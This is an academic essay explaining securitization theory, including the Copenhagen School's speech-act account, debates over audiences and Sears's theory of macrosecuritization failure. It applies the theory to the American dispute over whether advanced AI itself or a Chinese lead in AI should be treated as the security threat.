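# Securitization theory applied to AI: whether AI or China is presented as the threat

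## What does it mean to turn an issue into a security threat?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, one that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Researchers in Copenhagen, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed the theory within international relations between the late 1980s and 1998, and other scholars have since applied it to migration, epidemics, terrorism and climate change. It is also relevant to an American dispute over artificial intelligence, in which some speakers claim that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival, whoever builds it, while others claim that a Chinese lead in advanced AI threatens the United States. If enough people accepted either claim, it could justify measures that a government would not ordinarily take, though the two claims would probably justify different measures.

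When the Copenhagen School began its work, specialists disagreed about what the word "security" should cover. Traditionalists limited it to military force, while reformers wanted to include poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that the reformers had kept two of the traditionalists' assumptions: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He thought that if scholars kept widening the term, it would end up meaning everything that is politically desirable. Because of the word's history, calling pollution a security problem also suggests an attacker and a defence led by the state. Wæver therefore asked what makes something a security problem.

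### Security as a speech act

Wæver's answer starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences change a situation instead of describing it. A bride who says "I do" is getting married, so it makes more sense to ask whether her words worked than whether they are true. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, sets out the three layers Austin found in such speech acts: the words themselves, what the speaker does in saying them (warning, promising, betting), and the effect on those who hear them. Wæver put "security" in the middle layer. On his account, a minister who tells parliament that a strait is vital to national security is also taking the strait out of ordinary business and claiming for the state a "special right" to use whatever means it needs.

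Calling an issue a threat to a state's sovereignty has force because it implies that the issue must come before all others. If the state loses its sovereignty, somebody else will settle its disputes over schools and taxes. Wæver saw that this argument is useful to people in power, who can always try to take control of an issue by declaring it a matter of security.

Trying to turn an issue into a security threat is risky, though. Wæver compared it to raising a bet: the speaker turns one quarrel into a test of the whole political order, and stands to lose more if the test goes badly. His main case was Eastern Europe in the Cold War, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the system, which gave them a pretext for acting against whoever had gone too far. This worked for decades but stopped working in 1989, which Wæver called a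 speech-act failure. He located the breakdown inside the ruling elites, where nobody was willing to call the country to order any longer.

### The parts of a securitization

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online introduction to the theory, quotes many of the book's definitions.

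The referent object is whatever the speaker presents as being in danger and having a legitimate claim to survive. It is usually a state, but it can be a nation, a religious community, an industry or an animal species. Scholars disagree about whether it can be humanity as a whole. An existential threat is anything that would end the referent object as the kind of thing it is, so what counts as a threat varies with the object. A state's survival depends on its sovereignty, and Wæver argued that a nation's depends on its identity. The securitizing actor is the person or body that declares the referent object to be under threat. Political leaders and government departments do this most easily, but lobbyists and pressure groups can do it too.

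The audience consists of those whose acceptance the securitizing actor needs, which may be the public or a much smaller group of politicians and officers. The actor wants their consent to extraordinary measures, which break or suspend the normal rules, procedures or trade-offs of politics. Going to war is the classic example, and suspending civil rights is another. The 1998 book also describes functional actors, who strongly influence decisions in the field although they are neither the referent object nor the ones speaking up for it. For example, a company that owns a polluting factory can shape environmental policy without being under threat or warning of one.

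A speaker who presents an issue as an existential threat makes a securitizing move. The issue becomes securitized only if the audience accepts the claim. If the audience rejects it, the securitization fails, as an introduction from E-International Relations explains. In 1995, Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", but by 1998 the theory also required the audience's agreement. Who counts as the audience, and what counts as agreement, remains the most disputed part of the theory.

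Scholars disagree about whether an issue becomes securitized when people accept that it is a threat or only when emergency measures follow. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the 1998 book's standard, that the claim must resonate enough to make it possible to legitimize emergency measures. By that standard, the government need not have taken any. Other scholars look for the measures themselves. Oels (2012), in a review of the debate over climate change, reports that on the Copenhagen School's account the attempt to securitize the climate has failed, because there is no evidence that extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures followed. People can agree that something threatens their survival and still deal with it through committees and budgets, so an observer who looks only at their beliefs will report an emergency when nobody is acting as if there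 were one.

### Why some claims succeed

According to Baele and Thomson, securitization never succeeds automatically and depends on what the Copenhagen School called facilitating conditions. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde counted three. First, the claim has to follow the grammar of security, which requires an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out that is still open if people act in time. Without the deadline, the speaker has only described a problem, and without the way out, the audience has no reason to act. The second condition is the speaker's position. An audience is more likely to believe someone with authority on the matter, though that authority need not come from public office. The third is the nature of the threat. A claim is easier to sustain when it involves something people already regard as dangerous, such as tanks massed on a border or, for a claim about the environment,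 visibly foul water.

Military threats have an advantage on this last count. Wæver cites Buzan's explanation that armed force works quickly, can wreck what a society has built over centuries in every other field, and provokes outrage because it looks like an unfair way to compete.

A hypothetical case illustrates these conditions. Smoke from a power plant just across a border kills ten people a year in the country downwind. One night, the country where the plant stands fires a missile over the border and kills five. The plant kills more people, and will kill ten more next year, but the missile is what would prompt an emergency cabinet meeting.

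Neither event comes close to destroying the country. On Wæver's account, the main difference is that somebody sent the missile deliberately, whereas nobody at the power company wants the smoke to kill the ten people. He described security as a field in which one state tries to force its will on another, and he repeated Buzan's remark that environmental threats are generally unintentional. A government that lets the missile pass has suggested to its neighbour, and to its own citizens, that it may be unable to defend its sovereignty, and that doubt will affect every later dispute.

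The missile also fits the grammar of security. Another could follow within the hour, which creates a deadline, and air defences or a counterstrike offer a way out. Smoke from the plant creates no such deadline. Its victims die in hospital of ordinary lung and heart disease, doctors can link their deaths to the plant only through statistics, and an epidemiologist is more likely than a general to announce the result. The company that runs the plant, a functional actor in the 1998 book's terms, has a strong interest in keeping the argument technical.

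Still, these conditions only make it more or less likely that an issue will be treated as a security threat. A prime minister could say that the neighbour is knowingly poisoning the nation, that the border province will be uninhabitable within ten years, and that the air force must close the plant if diplomats cannot. If parliament agreed, the plant would be a security issue. The missile might not become one if the neighbour apologized for a misfire and paid the families while a joint commission investigated. Real cases show a similar mismatch between deaths and alarm. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments have treated terrorism as the emergency since September 2001.

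Calling the plant a security threat would change the remedy as well as the urgency. Wæver warned that the label steers people towards defence by the state, and he quoted another critic, Richard Moss, who thought that centralized responses are poorly suited to most environmental problems. Buzan and Moss both preferred to treat pollution as an economic problem, with producers and tax officials counting the damage as a cost. Filters on the chimney would save ten lives a year, whereas bombing the plant could easily kill more than ten people in an afternoon, so the economic approach might well be better for the people downwind.

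### Between ordinary politics and emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a range from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with non-politicized issues, and the public does not debate them. Politicized issues are part of public policy. They require decisions and money, and people argue about them under the normal rules. An issue is securitized once the audience has accepted that those rules may be set aside. The smoke is non-politicized as long as nobody has measured it. It becomes politicized once newspapers print the death toll and ministers start negotiating over emission limits, and it would become securitized if parliament accepted the prime minister's speech about the air force. An issue can move in either direction or stay where it is for decades.

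Many dangers seem to fall somewhere between the politicized and the securitized. Framing an issue as a risk presents it as a possible harm that governments should manage by precaution and regulation, without declaring an emergency. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) called this framing "riskification" and treated it as a speech act of its own kind. He disagreed with writers who had argued that risk was simply the new form of security, a way to make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to hypothetical dangers. He separated riskification from securitization by the type of cause each deals with. Securitization deals with direct causes of harm, like the missile in flight, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible. For the missile, these might include a launch system with poor safeguards or the lack of a telephone line between the two commands,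 and addressing them would take a government years of inspections and agreements.

A risk-based framing falls between routine politics and emergency. This placement is approximate because, for Corry, risk has its own logic and is not a milder form of securitization. He thought it had different advantages and dangers from security politics.

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. Wæver took his model from détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. The West German leader Willy Brandt argued for stabilizing the status quo in Eastern Europe in order to overcome it. He reasoned that communist governments with less to fear would have fewer excuses for treating every Western contact as an attack. The peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges, which a government can meet by ordinary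 means. Wæver thought this policy had softened the communist regimes enough for another kind of change to become possible, though he did not claim that it brought them down in 1989.

After desecuritization, people no longer think of an issue as a matter of survival, much as most Europeans do not wonder whether Denmark will invade Sweden. This is different from feeling safe. In Wæver's usage, a country has "security" when it faces a threat and has taken some measure against it, and "insecurity" when it faces a threat and has taken none. People in both situations are still thinking about survival. Wæver usually preferred desecuritization, which he summed up as "less security, more politics!" Some critics reply that certain dangers, such as the climate crisis, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment.

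### Whether the threat is real

These definitions don't require the threat to exist. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka explain that, for securitization theorists, an issue becomes a security matter through the interaction between a speaker and an audience, not because of its objective features. Their opening example is George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no such stockpiles. By the theory's criteria, the securitization still succeeded, because the audience accepted the claim and the war followed. Conversely, a real danger such as smoke can kill people for years without anyone persuading a government to treat it as an emergency.

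Wæver accepted that threats can be real and that a country facing invasion needs a military response. He argued that the size of a danger does not by itself explain who declares an emergency or whether anyone listens, so scholars have to study both. Mainstream security scholars have complained that the Copenhagen School does not take threats to national security seriously enough, and this criticism is fair at least when officials need advice. An official who must choose which of two dangers to prepare for can learn from the theory which one the public would more readily accept as a threat. To find out whether advanced AI or a Chinese lead in it is the greater danger, the official would need evidence about AI systems and about China.

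## Who must accept the claim, and how can acceptance be observed?

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made securitization depend on the audience's agreement. They wrote that the claim must resonate with the audience, but did not explain how to measure resonance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka collect later criticisms in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. Michael Williams called the concept of the audience "radically underdeveloped", and even Wæver conceded that it needed a better definition. Jackson, who studied trafficking in people and drugs in post-Soviet Central Asia, suggested treating a policy change as the sign that an audience has accepted a claim. But policies change by degrees, so a scholar would still have to decide how much change is enough.

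Requiring the audience's acceptance is also hard to reconcile with the idea of security as a speech act. A bride's "I do" works whether or not the guests approve. If "security" worked the same way, a minister could change the status of an issue just by saying the word, without anyone's agreement. If the audience has to agree, the minister has only made a proposal. Another critic, McDonald, thought the Copenhagen School would almost certainly have to play down either the speech act or the role of the audience.

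### Which audience?

Most attempts to repair the theory keep the audience and try to describe it better. Thierry Balzacq began this work in 2005 by redescribing securitization as a "situated interactive activity". Baele and Thomson credit him, among others, with giving the audience a more active role and bringing in the claim's context and the power relations between those involved. In the original theory, a successful speech act changes the situation around it. Balzacq argued that the situation also affects how people hear the speech and what they think of the speaker. A general who warns of a missile attack a week after a test launch will probably get a better hearing than one who gives the same warning in a quiet year. This helps explain why the same words succeed on one occasion and fail on another, but most scholars who write about context have listed its components without showing which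 ones make the difference.

Paul Roe's *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008) draws on Balzacq's ideas to study Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It distinguishes moral support, which is agreement that a threat is real, from formal support, which is authorization of a particular measure by those with the power to give it. Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but secured Parliament's formal support, and British troops went to war. British law did not strictly require a parliamentary vote, because ministers can commit troops under the Crown's prerogative, but it is hard to see how Blair could have gone ahead after losing one.

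Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that ultimately empowers somebody to act. When Britain went to war in Iraq in 2003, that audience was Parliament. The public still mattered, since members of Parliament face voters, but its disapproval did not stop the war.

Mark Salter, also writing in 2008, distinguished audiences in popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. He drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who analysed social life as a series of performances. His example was Canada's air transport security agency. A story about one dangerous passenger might persuade a television audience that airports need new scanners, whereas engineers would want to know how often the scanners miss a weapon. Convincing the engineers therefore does not mean convincing the voters, or the reverse. Salter did not explain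 how a claim moves from one setting to another. Léonard and Kaunert tried to fill this gap with a model from John Kingdon, a scholar of public policy, who held that policies change when a recognized problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together.

In *Agents without agency* (2016), Côté compared 32 empirical studies of securitization and argued that audiences are active participants who can affect what a community regards as a security matter. Instead of simply accepting or rejecting a claim, a legislature can ask for evidence, narrow the definition of the threat or attach conditions to the powers it grants. *Social Securitization Theory*, a dissertation that also draws on 32 studies, likewise treats the audience as central and defines it by its responsibility for authorizing and legitimizing security policy. Baele and Thomson cite research by Lahav and Courtemanche,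 who found that many people did not accept migrants as a security threat because their response to the claim depended on their ideology.

According to Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, scholars have mostly studied securitizations that succeeded, so Côté could not easily have avoided a sample weighted toward successful cases. Such cases can show that audiences take part, but they are a poor guide to how often audiences refuse.

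### Doing without the audience

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, would remove the audience's approval from the definition of successful securitization. On her account, securitization succeeds when somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person (or someone acting on their instructions) then behaves differently, and they justify the new behaviour by pointing to the threat. The action can be ordinary, and the threat doesn't have to be existential. Floyd suspects that the audience, a late addition to the theory, became popular because most scholars in the field disapprove of securitization, and requiring an audience's consent reduces the number of cases they have to recognize.

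Floyd's main argument is that a securitizing move is a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect whoever is in danger, or both, and that the audience is whoever the speaker addresses. An aggressor who believes the warning and backs down has accepted the claim, but no securitization follows because nobody needs to act. If the aggressor ignores the warning, action becomes more likely. Sometimes the speaker acts without waiting for a response. In March 2013 the United States threatened North Korea with "the full range of our capabilities" and backed up the threat with a large joint exercise with South Korea. Floyd considers that issue already securitized, however North Korea responded.

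Promises of protection are just as unpredictable. The people in danger may reject the promise, and the speaker may act anyway. Floyd cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who observed that there was no evidence that ordinary Iraqis wanted the United States to free them in 2003. Since the audience's answer decides some cases and makes no difference in others, she concludes that it cannot be part of the definition of securitization.

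This argument works against the audiences Floyd has chosen, but Roe was writing about different ones. Floyd's audiences, such as North Koreans and Iraqis, have no vote on American budgets. A president can order soldiers to act but cannot order Congress to pass a law. Floyd uses the term "securitizing requests" for appeals by pressure groups that want someone else to act, and by that standard a president asking Congress for a law seems to be making a request too. Scholars can use her criterion to show that Congress acted, but they still have to study the people who voted to explain why it passed one bill and not another.

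Floyd also anticipates the objection that her criterion makes securitization indistinguishable from ordinary politics. She replies that this troubles only scholars who believe they understand the meaning of securitization better than practitioners do. Her reply is a little too quick, because she accepts that some actors securitize issues for status or funding. Under her criterion, an agency could expand an old research programme, justify the expansion by a foreign threat and count as having securitized the subject. Her demand for a stated justification is still worth keeping, because without it an observer cannot tell whether a government acted because of the threat or would have done the same anyway.

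The scholars usually grouped as the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, focus less on speeches than on the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers, who share methods, databases and a claim to know more about threats than anyone else. As these officials extend their work, they link migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, and governments come to handle all of them as security problems. Balzacq applied this approach to the European Union's information systems and found that linking the databases widened the field of security and turned some officials into security professionals. Basaran studied the waiting zones inside airports and argued that governments often create such apparently exceptional places through ordinary laws. If this is right, an issue can become a matter of security without anyone declaring an emergency or asking an audience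 to accept one.

Wæver reasonably asked Huysmans how a scholar who stops defining security by the form of the claim can know that these new practices are security at all. Checking visas against a database is similar work to checking tax returns, so the scholar needs some way to distinguish them. Routine practices also depend on consent, since a legislature passed the ordinary law and pays for the database. Even so, the Paris School is right that an observer who looks only at speeches will miss a lot. An export official who adds a few more computer chips to a licensing list every spring might eventually restrict trade more than a presidential address would.

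### A three-step test

Researchers have applied the theory in contradictory ways, as Stritzel (2007) complained, and Wæver admitted in 2003 that their studies followed no standard format. Baele and Thomson add that researchers rarely explain how they selected the speeches they analyse. Cases are easier to compare when researchers ask of each one whether someone made a securitizing move, whether the relevant audience accepted it, and whether anyone with the power to do so adopted an extraordinary measure.

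To show that a securitizing move has occurred, an observer needs a dated speech or document in which an identifiable actor says that something faces a threat to its survival and calls for measures outside ordinary politics. Floyd would not require the threat to survival, but without it, a securitizing move is difficult to distinguish from a risk-based framing, in which the speaker also warns of harm and asks for action. The observer should also decide in advance which speeches to read, such as every presidential address to Congress over five years, because anyone who searches for alarming quotations will find some.

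One way to identify who must accept the claim is to start with the proposed measure and find who can authorize it. Votes, signatures and budgets are evidence of formal support, but moral support is harder to establish. A poll can help if it asks about this particular threat and what respondents would give up to meet it. Another good sign is that opponents stop disputing the danger and argue only about the remedy. A vote for a measure doesn't prove belief in the threat, since a senator may support a defence bill because of a factory in their home state. What legislators say in debate can help distinguish belief from other motives, though they have reasons to exaggerate their conviction.

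The last step requires a measure that somebody has adopted and a standard for calling it extraordinary. Floyd's definition of success doesn't need such a standard, but she supplies a usable one for liberal democracies. New laws and emergency powers count if people consider them permissible only because of the threat. Using existing security forces or emergency laws on an unfamiliar problem also counts. Anything that non-emergency law already allows is ordinary. Floyd also cites later articles by Roe, who argued that fast-tracked legislation can belong to extraordinary politics, and Salter, who argued that merely continuing an old policy is not enough. Those responsible for the measure should justify it by the threat, and the observer should check whether they had planned it before the alarm began.

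Many cases will pass only part of the test. Floyd thinks the 1998 book itself implies a scale, on which an issue is securitized when the audience accepts the claim, but the securitization is successful only when extraordinary measures follow. Climate change, on the reading that Oels reports, has not reached the top of that scale. Blair had formal support and went to war, but he did not have the public's moral support. A measure that officials introduce through routine, without any public claim, fails at the first step but may still change people's lives considerably. Reporting the result of each step and naming the audience is more informative than giving a single verdict.

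### Four American measures

The enabling audience in the United States depends on the legal instrument. A speaker who has persuaded everyone needed for one measure may still be far short of the votes for another.

| Measure | Whose authorization it needs | Who can still obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, acting under the Constitution or an existing statute | Courts, or Congress if it passes a law against the order |
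| Statute | A majority in the House and in the Senate, usually after 60 senators agree to end debate, and the president (or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto) | Courts |
| Appropriation | The same people as for a statute, usually every year | Either chamber, by refusing to renew the money |
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | The House, if the treaty needs money or a new law |

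Congress is often part of the audience for an executive order, because it consented long before by passing the statute that the order relies on. Baele and Thomson describe an order of 2 April 2020 in which Donald Trump, who had declared the country to be at war with an invisible enemy, put two cabinet secretaries in charge of coordinating the production of medical supplies. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950 to deal with a very different enemy. A president who can use an old statute like this needs to persuade far fewer people than one who needs a new law.

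Suppose a president announces that AI systems able to design their own successors threaten human survival, and proposes a treaty with China to limit the computing power anyone may use to train such a system. Polls find that 70 per cent of Americans agree about the danger and support the limit. In the Senate, 60 members vote for the treaty and 40 vote against it. It fails because, with all 100 members present, it needs 67 votes.

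The public has given its moral support, but the claim has still not led to the measure. Some of the 40 senators may think the danger is imaginary. Others may fully accept the danger but reject the measure because they expect China to cheat. The senators may also represent few people. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the 17 least populous states, which elect that many, contain fewer than one in ten Americans. Voters who told a pollster that they agreed may also care more about prices or health care when they choose a senator.

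The same 60 senators could end debate on a bill to license large training runs inside the United States, and then pass it. If the House and the president agreed, it would become law, but the licensing agency would have no inspectors until Congress funded them. The president might not need a bill to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, because existing statutes give the executive branch wide powers over exports. A speaker who presents China as the threat may therefore need the consent of fewer people than one who presents AI itself as the threat and wants other countries to sign an agreement. If the president responded to the treaty's defeat by declaring an emergency and imposing the computing limit on American companies by executive order, they would probably sue, and judges would become the audience whose acceptance mattered most.

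## Can humanity as a whole be what is protected?

The president who proposed the computing treaty was asking senators to protect all of humanity, while a president who restricts chip exports asks them to protect only the United States. Securitization theorists have long thought that the nation is a better referent object than humanity. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain why the Copenhagen School had concentrated on mid-sized groups, often but not always states. Such groups easily come to see each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect one person or the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

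Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued in 1998 that rivalries between nations sustain themselves and strengthen each group's sense of "we". French newspaper readers in 1900 could follow the growth of the German army, and each new regiment gave French ministers another reason to ask for money and reminded readers that they were French. Humanity has no such rival, so people have few occasions to think of themselves as members of it.

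People from particular countries make many of the things that might destroy humanity. A physicist who warns that atomic bombs could end civilization also tells the audience that a foreign government might soon have some. The warning can therefore strengthen the case for national armament, even if the physicist wanted the opposite.

### Threats above the level of the state

By 2009 Buzan and Wæver thought their theory had neglected the levels between the nation and the whole world. They introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization above the state level, with a civilization or all humanity as the referent object. They proposed four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "global war on terror". A successful macrosecuritization ties smaller security claims together and often ranks them. Buzan and Wæver called this network of linked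 claims a constellation. During the Cold War, for example, a government fighting local rebels could present its war as part of the defence of the free world and expect help from Washington. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori 2024), a study of how Beijing has used and answered such claims, sets out Buzan and Wæver's scheme in detail.

They also distinguished four kinds of universal claim. Some speakers defend an ideology that they believe would improve life for everyone, such as Marxism or Christianity. Others, such as the Nazis, claim superior rights for one group. Still others defend existing international institutions, such as state sovereignty. The fourth kind of claim, that humanity or the planet faces a physical threat, is the only one about human survival itself.

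The Cold War suggests that size alone does not disqualify a referent object. "The free world" was much larger than any nation, but it had a rival of the same kind, and the contest between them shaped world politics for four decades. Climate change has no such enemy and has not led to emergency measures. Even with an enemy, securitization can fail. Vuori cites Bubandt's research on Indonesia, where anti-communism fitted local ideas about "bad elements" that threaten society, but the war on terror did not work in the same way.

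Advanced AI may be an unusual physical threat because speakers can plausibly describe it, unlike carbon dioxide, as an adversary with aims of its own. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Futerman observes that people who warn about superintelligence on humanity's behalf typically cast the machine as the threatening "Other". Still, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it may be a less convincing enemy than an existing foreign army.

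Humanity also lacks the institutions that make national emergencies easy to declare. Vuori points out that most legal systems provide for a national emergency, whereas an international body that declares a climate emergency gains no official new powers. Pandemic declarations by the World Health Organization perhaps have the most potential to confer such powers. A group of atomic scientists uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close they think humanity is to catastrophe. They can move its hands forward whenever they like, but there is no legislature for humanity as a whole that could authorize a response. In *A Timely Prophet*, Vuori (2010) treats the resetting of the clock as a series of securitizing and desecuritizing moves with a global referent object.

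### Sears's theory of failure

In *Existential security*, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a framework for security policy that puts the survival of humankind first. It deals with threats of human origin that could cause the collapse of civilization or, at worst, human extinction. Sears thought that "human security", which concentrates on individual citizens, could not cope with such threats, and that national security might make them worse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also titled *Existential security*, asked whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or extend the reach of the powerful.

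In his University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Sears examines why states so rarely act on warnings about human survival. His definition of macrosecuritization failure, which Futerman quotes, requires that someone with a reasonable claim to speak legitimately on an issue present it as an existential threat to humanity and offer hope of survival through extraordinary action. The failure occurs when states then do not respond strongly enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger".

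Sears attributed these failures to a conflict between two security narratives that can begin from the same invention. Humanity securitization puts the survival of humankind first, while national securitization puts the survival or power of one nation first.

| | Humanity securitization | National securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humankind | One nation |
| Threat | The technology or process itself | A rival state |
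| Usual measures | Mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence and a race for supremacy |
| Atomic energy in 1945 | Put it under international control | Have the bomb, and more of them, before the rival does |

No world government can declare an emergency for humanity or enforce the measures, so Sears gave the decisive role to the great powers, which are both the main securitizing actors and the main audience. They may agree that a common threat takes precedence over their other concerns if humanity securitization prevails among them. If national securitization prevails, each puts its own power first and the warning of a common threat fails.

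In a separate paper, Sears proposed that a state is a great power if it has the material means to destroy humanity. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, reports in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) that the United States, Russia and China met this standard. A large majority of other countries cannot make up for the absence of these three. Dozens of states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has. The campaign for that treaty made a humanitarian argument that drew on the language of human security. Vuori thinks this argument was more effective than the older appeal to the survival of the species.

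### What decides which narrative prevails

Sears named three variables that affect how the great powers choose between the narratives: the stability of the distribution of power, the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, and political leaders' beliefs about threats.

The stability of power might matter when two governments consider a joint limit on a new weapon. If they are evenly matched and expect to remain so, the limit burdens them about equally. If one is catching up, its leaders may suspect the other side of wanting to freeze its lead, and the stronger state's leaders may be reluctant to give up an advantage while they still have it. Each government can then describe the limit as a danger to the nation, even though the weapon is no less dangerous than before.

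Domestic securitizing actors compete for policymakers' attention. An air force that would operate a weapon and a company that would build it both have a reason to emphasize the foreign rival. Scientists who want the weapon banned may have more knowledge but less access. Futerman writes that advocates of national securitization outmanoeuvred the physicists who sought international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Expert communities had more success with the ozone hole and nuclear winter.

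Leaders' beliefs matter because two presidents can read the same intelligence report and fear different things. One may conclude that the weapon means nobody can win a war, and the other that the rival would use any pause to get ahead. In Sears's account, macrosecuritization fails when the three variables together make fear of "the Other" stronger than fear of the existential threat. When the variables have opposing effects, as when power is stable but a leader trusts nobody, it is hard to predict which narrative will prevail.

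### A ban on germ weapons

Sears examined ten cases, which Futerman lists as the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. Four were at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. Sears studied three of the ten in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, when early plans for international control gave way to an arms race; the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972; and AI from 2014 onwards.

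The great powers reached an agreement in only one of the three cases, the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which governments were less willing to give up. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and in the preamble the parties say they are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

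The convention seems to fit Sears's theory well, since two hostile superpowers, neither about to overtake the other decisively, gave up an entire class of weapons in the name of humanity. But the Nixon administration also believed that germ weapons added little to the security of a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and that a ban would discourage poorer states from acquiring them. An official who cared only about American power could have supported the convention for those reasons, so it doesn't prove that humanity securitization prevailed.

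Belfield raises the more damaging objection that the Soviet Union cheated. After signing the convention, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one that came close to nuclear weapons in destructive capacity. The convention provided for no inspections that might have exposed the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

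The three-step test gives different results for the two superpowers. American leaders proposed the measure, obtained the Senate's consent and dismantled their offensive programme. The Soviet government formally supported a ban it did not intend to keep. The convention was a partial success at best under Sears's own definition, which depends on whether the response was sufficient to reduce the danger. It probably helped discourage other states from arming openly, but the danger from one of the two most powerful signatories grew for nearly two decades.

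Belfield also asks why Sears left out the limits on ballistic missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1972. These limits would support Sears's emphasis on great-power consensus, but they would give less support to his contrast between the narratives, since each government could defend the limits as a way to preserve its own nuclear deterrent. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further and argues that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security.

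### What Sears concluded about AI

Sears counted AI among the failures. As Belfield reports, the great powers had not agreed that it was an existential threat requiring extraordinary action. Futerman cites the dissertation for the view that governments had historically securitized AI as a technology for national supremacy. On this account, warnings about AI had already met the same obstacle as warnings about atomic energy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 statements by government agencies, technical organizations and the media, also identifies a tension between protecting the nation and protecting humanity.

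Sears reached this conclusion in a dissertation he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was judging a period when few legislators had used a capable AI system and most warnings concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. He could not observe how governments would respond once the technology was in ordinary use.

Sears's other two detailed cases also have end dates, while the AI case was still open when he wrote. A historian can call the 1946 plans for atomic control a failure, because the negotiations ended without an agreement and an arms race followed. For AI, Sears could say only that the great powers had not yet agreed. A scholar studying biological weapons in 1967, a year before the British proposal, would also have reported a failure.

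### How much can ten cases show?

Ten cases are few, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons, and global warming and the climate emergency are the same problem under two names. Even if each of Sears's three variables could take only two values, one favouring humanity and one favouring the nation, there would be eight combinations, and the three detailed cases could cover at most three of them. The convention is the only success among those three cases. If Soviet cheating makes it a failure, the detailed comparison contains no successes, and a scholar cannot learn from failures alone which condition would have led to success.

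The wider set contains other successes, but they may have a simpler explanation. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, so governments could ban those gases at a tolerable cost. Biological weapons were of limited use to countries with nuclear arsenals. Giving up nuclear weapons or fossil fuels would have been a much greater sacrifice for the great powers. Perhaps they agree to protect humanity when doing so requires little sacrifice, whichever narrative their leaders prefer. To tell the two explanations apart, a scholar would need cases in which the great powers made a very large sacrifice for humanity's sake, or refused a small one because of their rivalry.

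Sears's definition of failure refers to an insufficient response by states and doesn't mention rivalry, so it leaves open whether rivalry causes failure. The reasoning can still become circular when a scholar has to decide which narrative prevailed. If the only evidence for national securitization in the 1940s is that the United States kept its bombs and the Soviet Union built its own, the scholar has inferred the cause from the outcome, and no outcome could count against the theory. Diaries, cabinet minutes and speeches from before the decision would be better evidence. Sears's variables can also help if the scholar assesses them without reference to how the negotiations ended.

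The definition also combines persuasion with its results, which the three-step test separates. Governments might ignore every warning about a weapon, then scrap it ten years later because it was too expensive. The people who gave the warnings would have failed to persuade them, but humanity would be safer. Or governments might believe the warnings and adopt drastic measures that don't work.

Sears counted non-proliferation and nuclear winter as at least partial successes, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They call the existing explanations ad hoc and propose one based on how people think about time. In their view, calling something a threat to human survival implies that humanity's time may run out. Accepting this would call the system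 of sovereign states into question, so policymakers who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, treating nuclear weapons or a warmer climate as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

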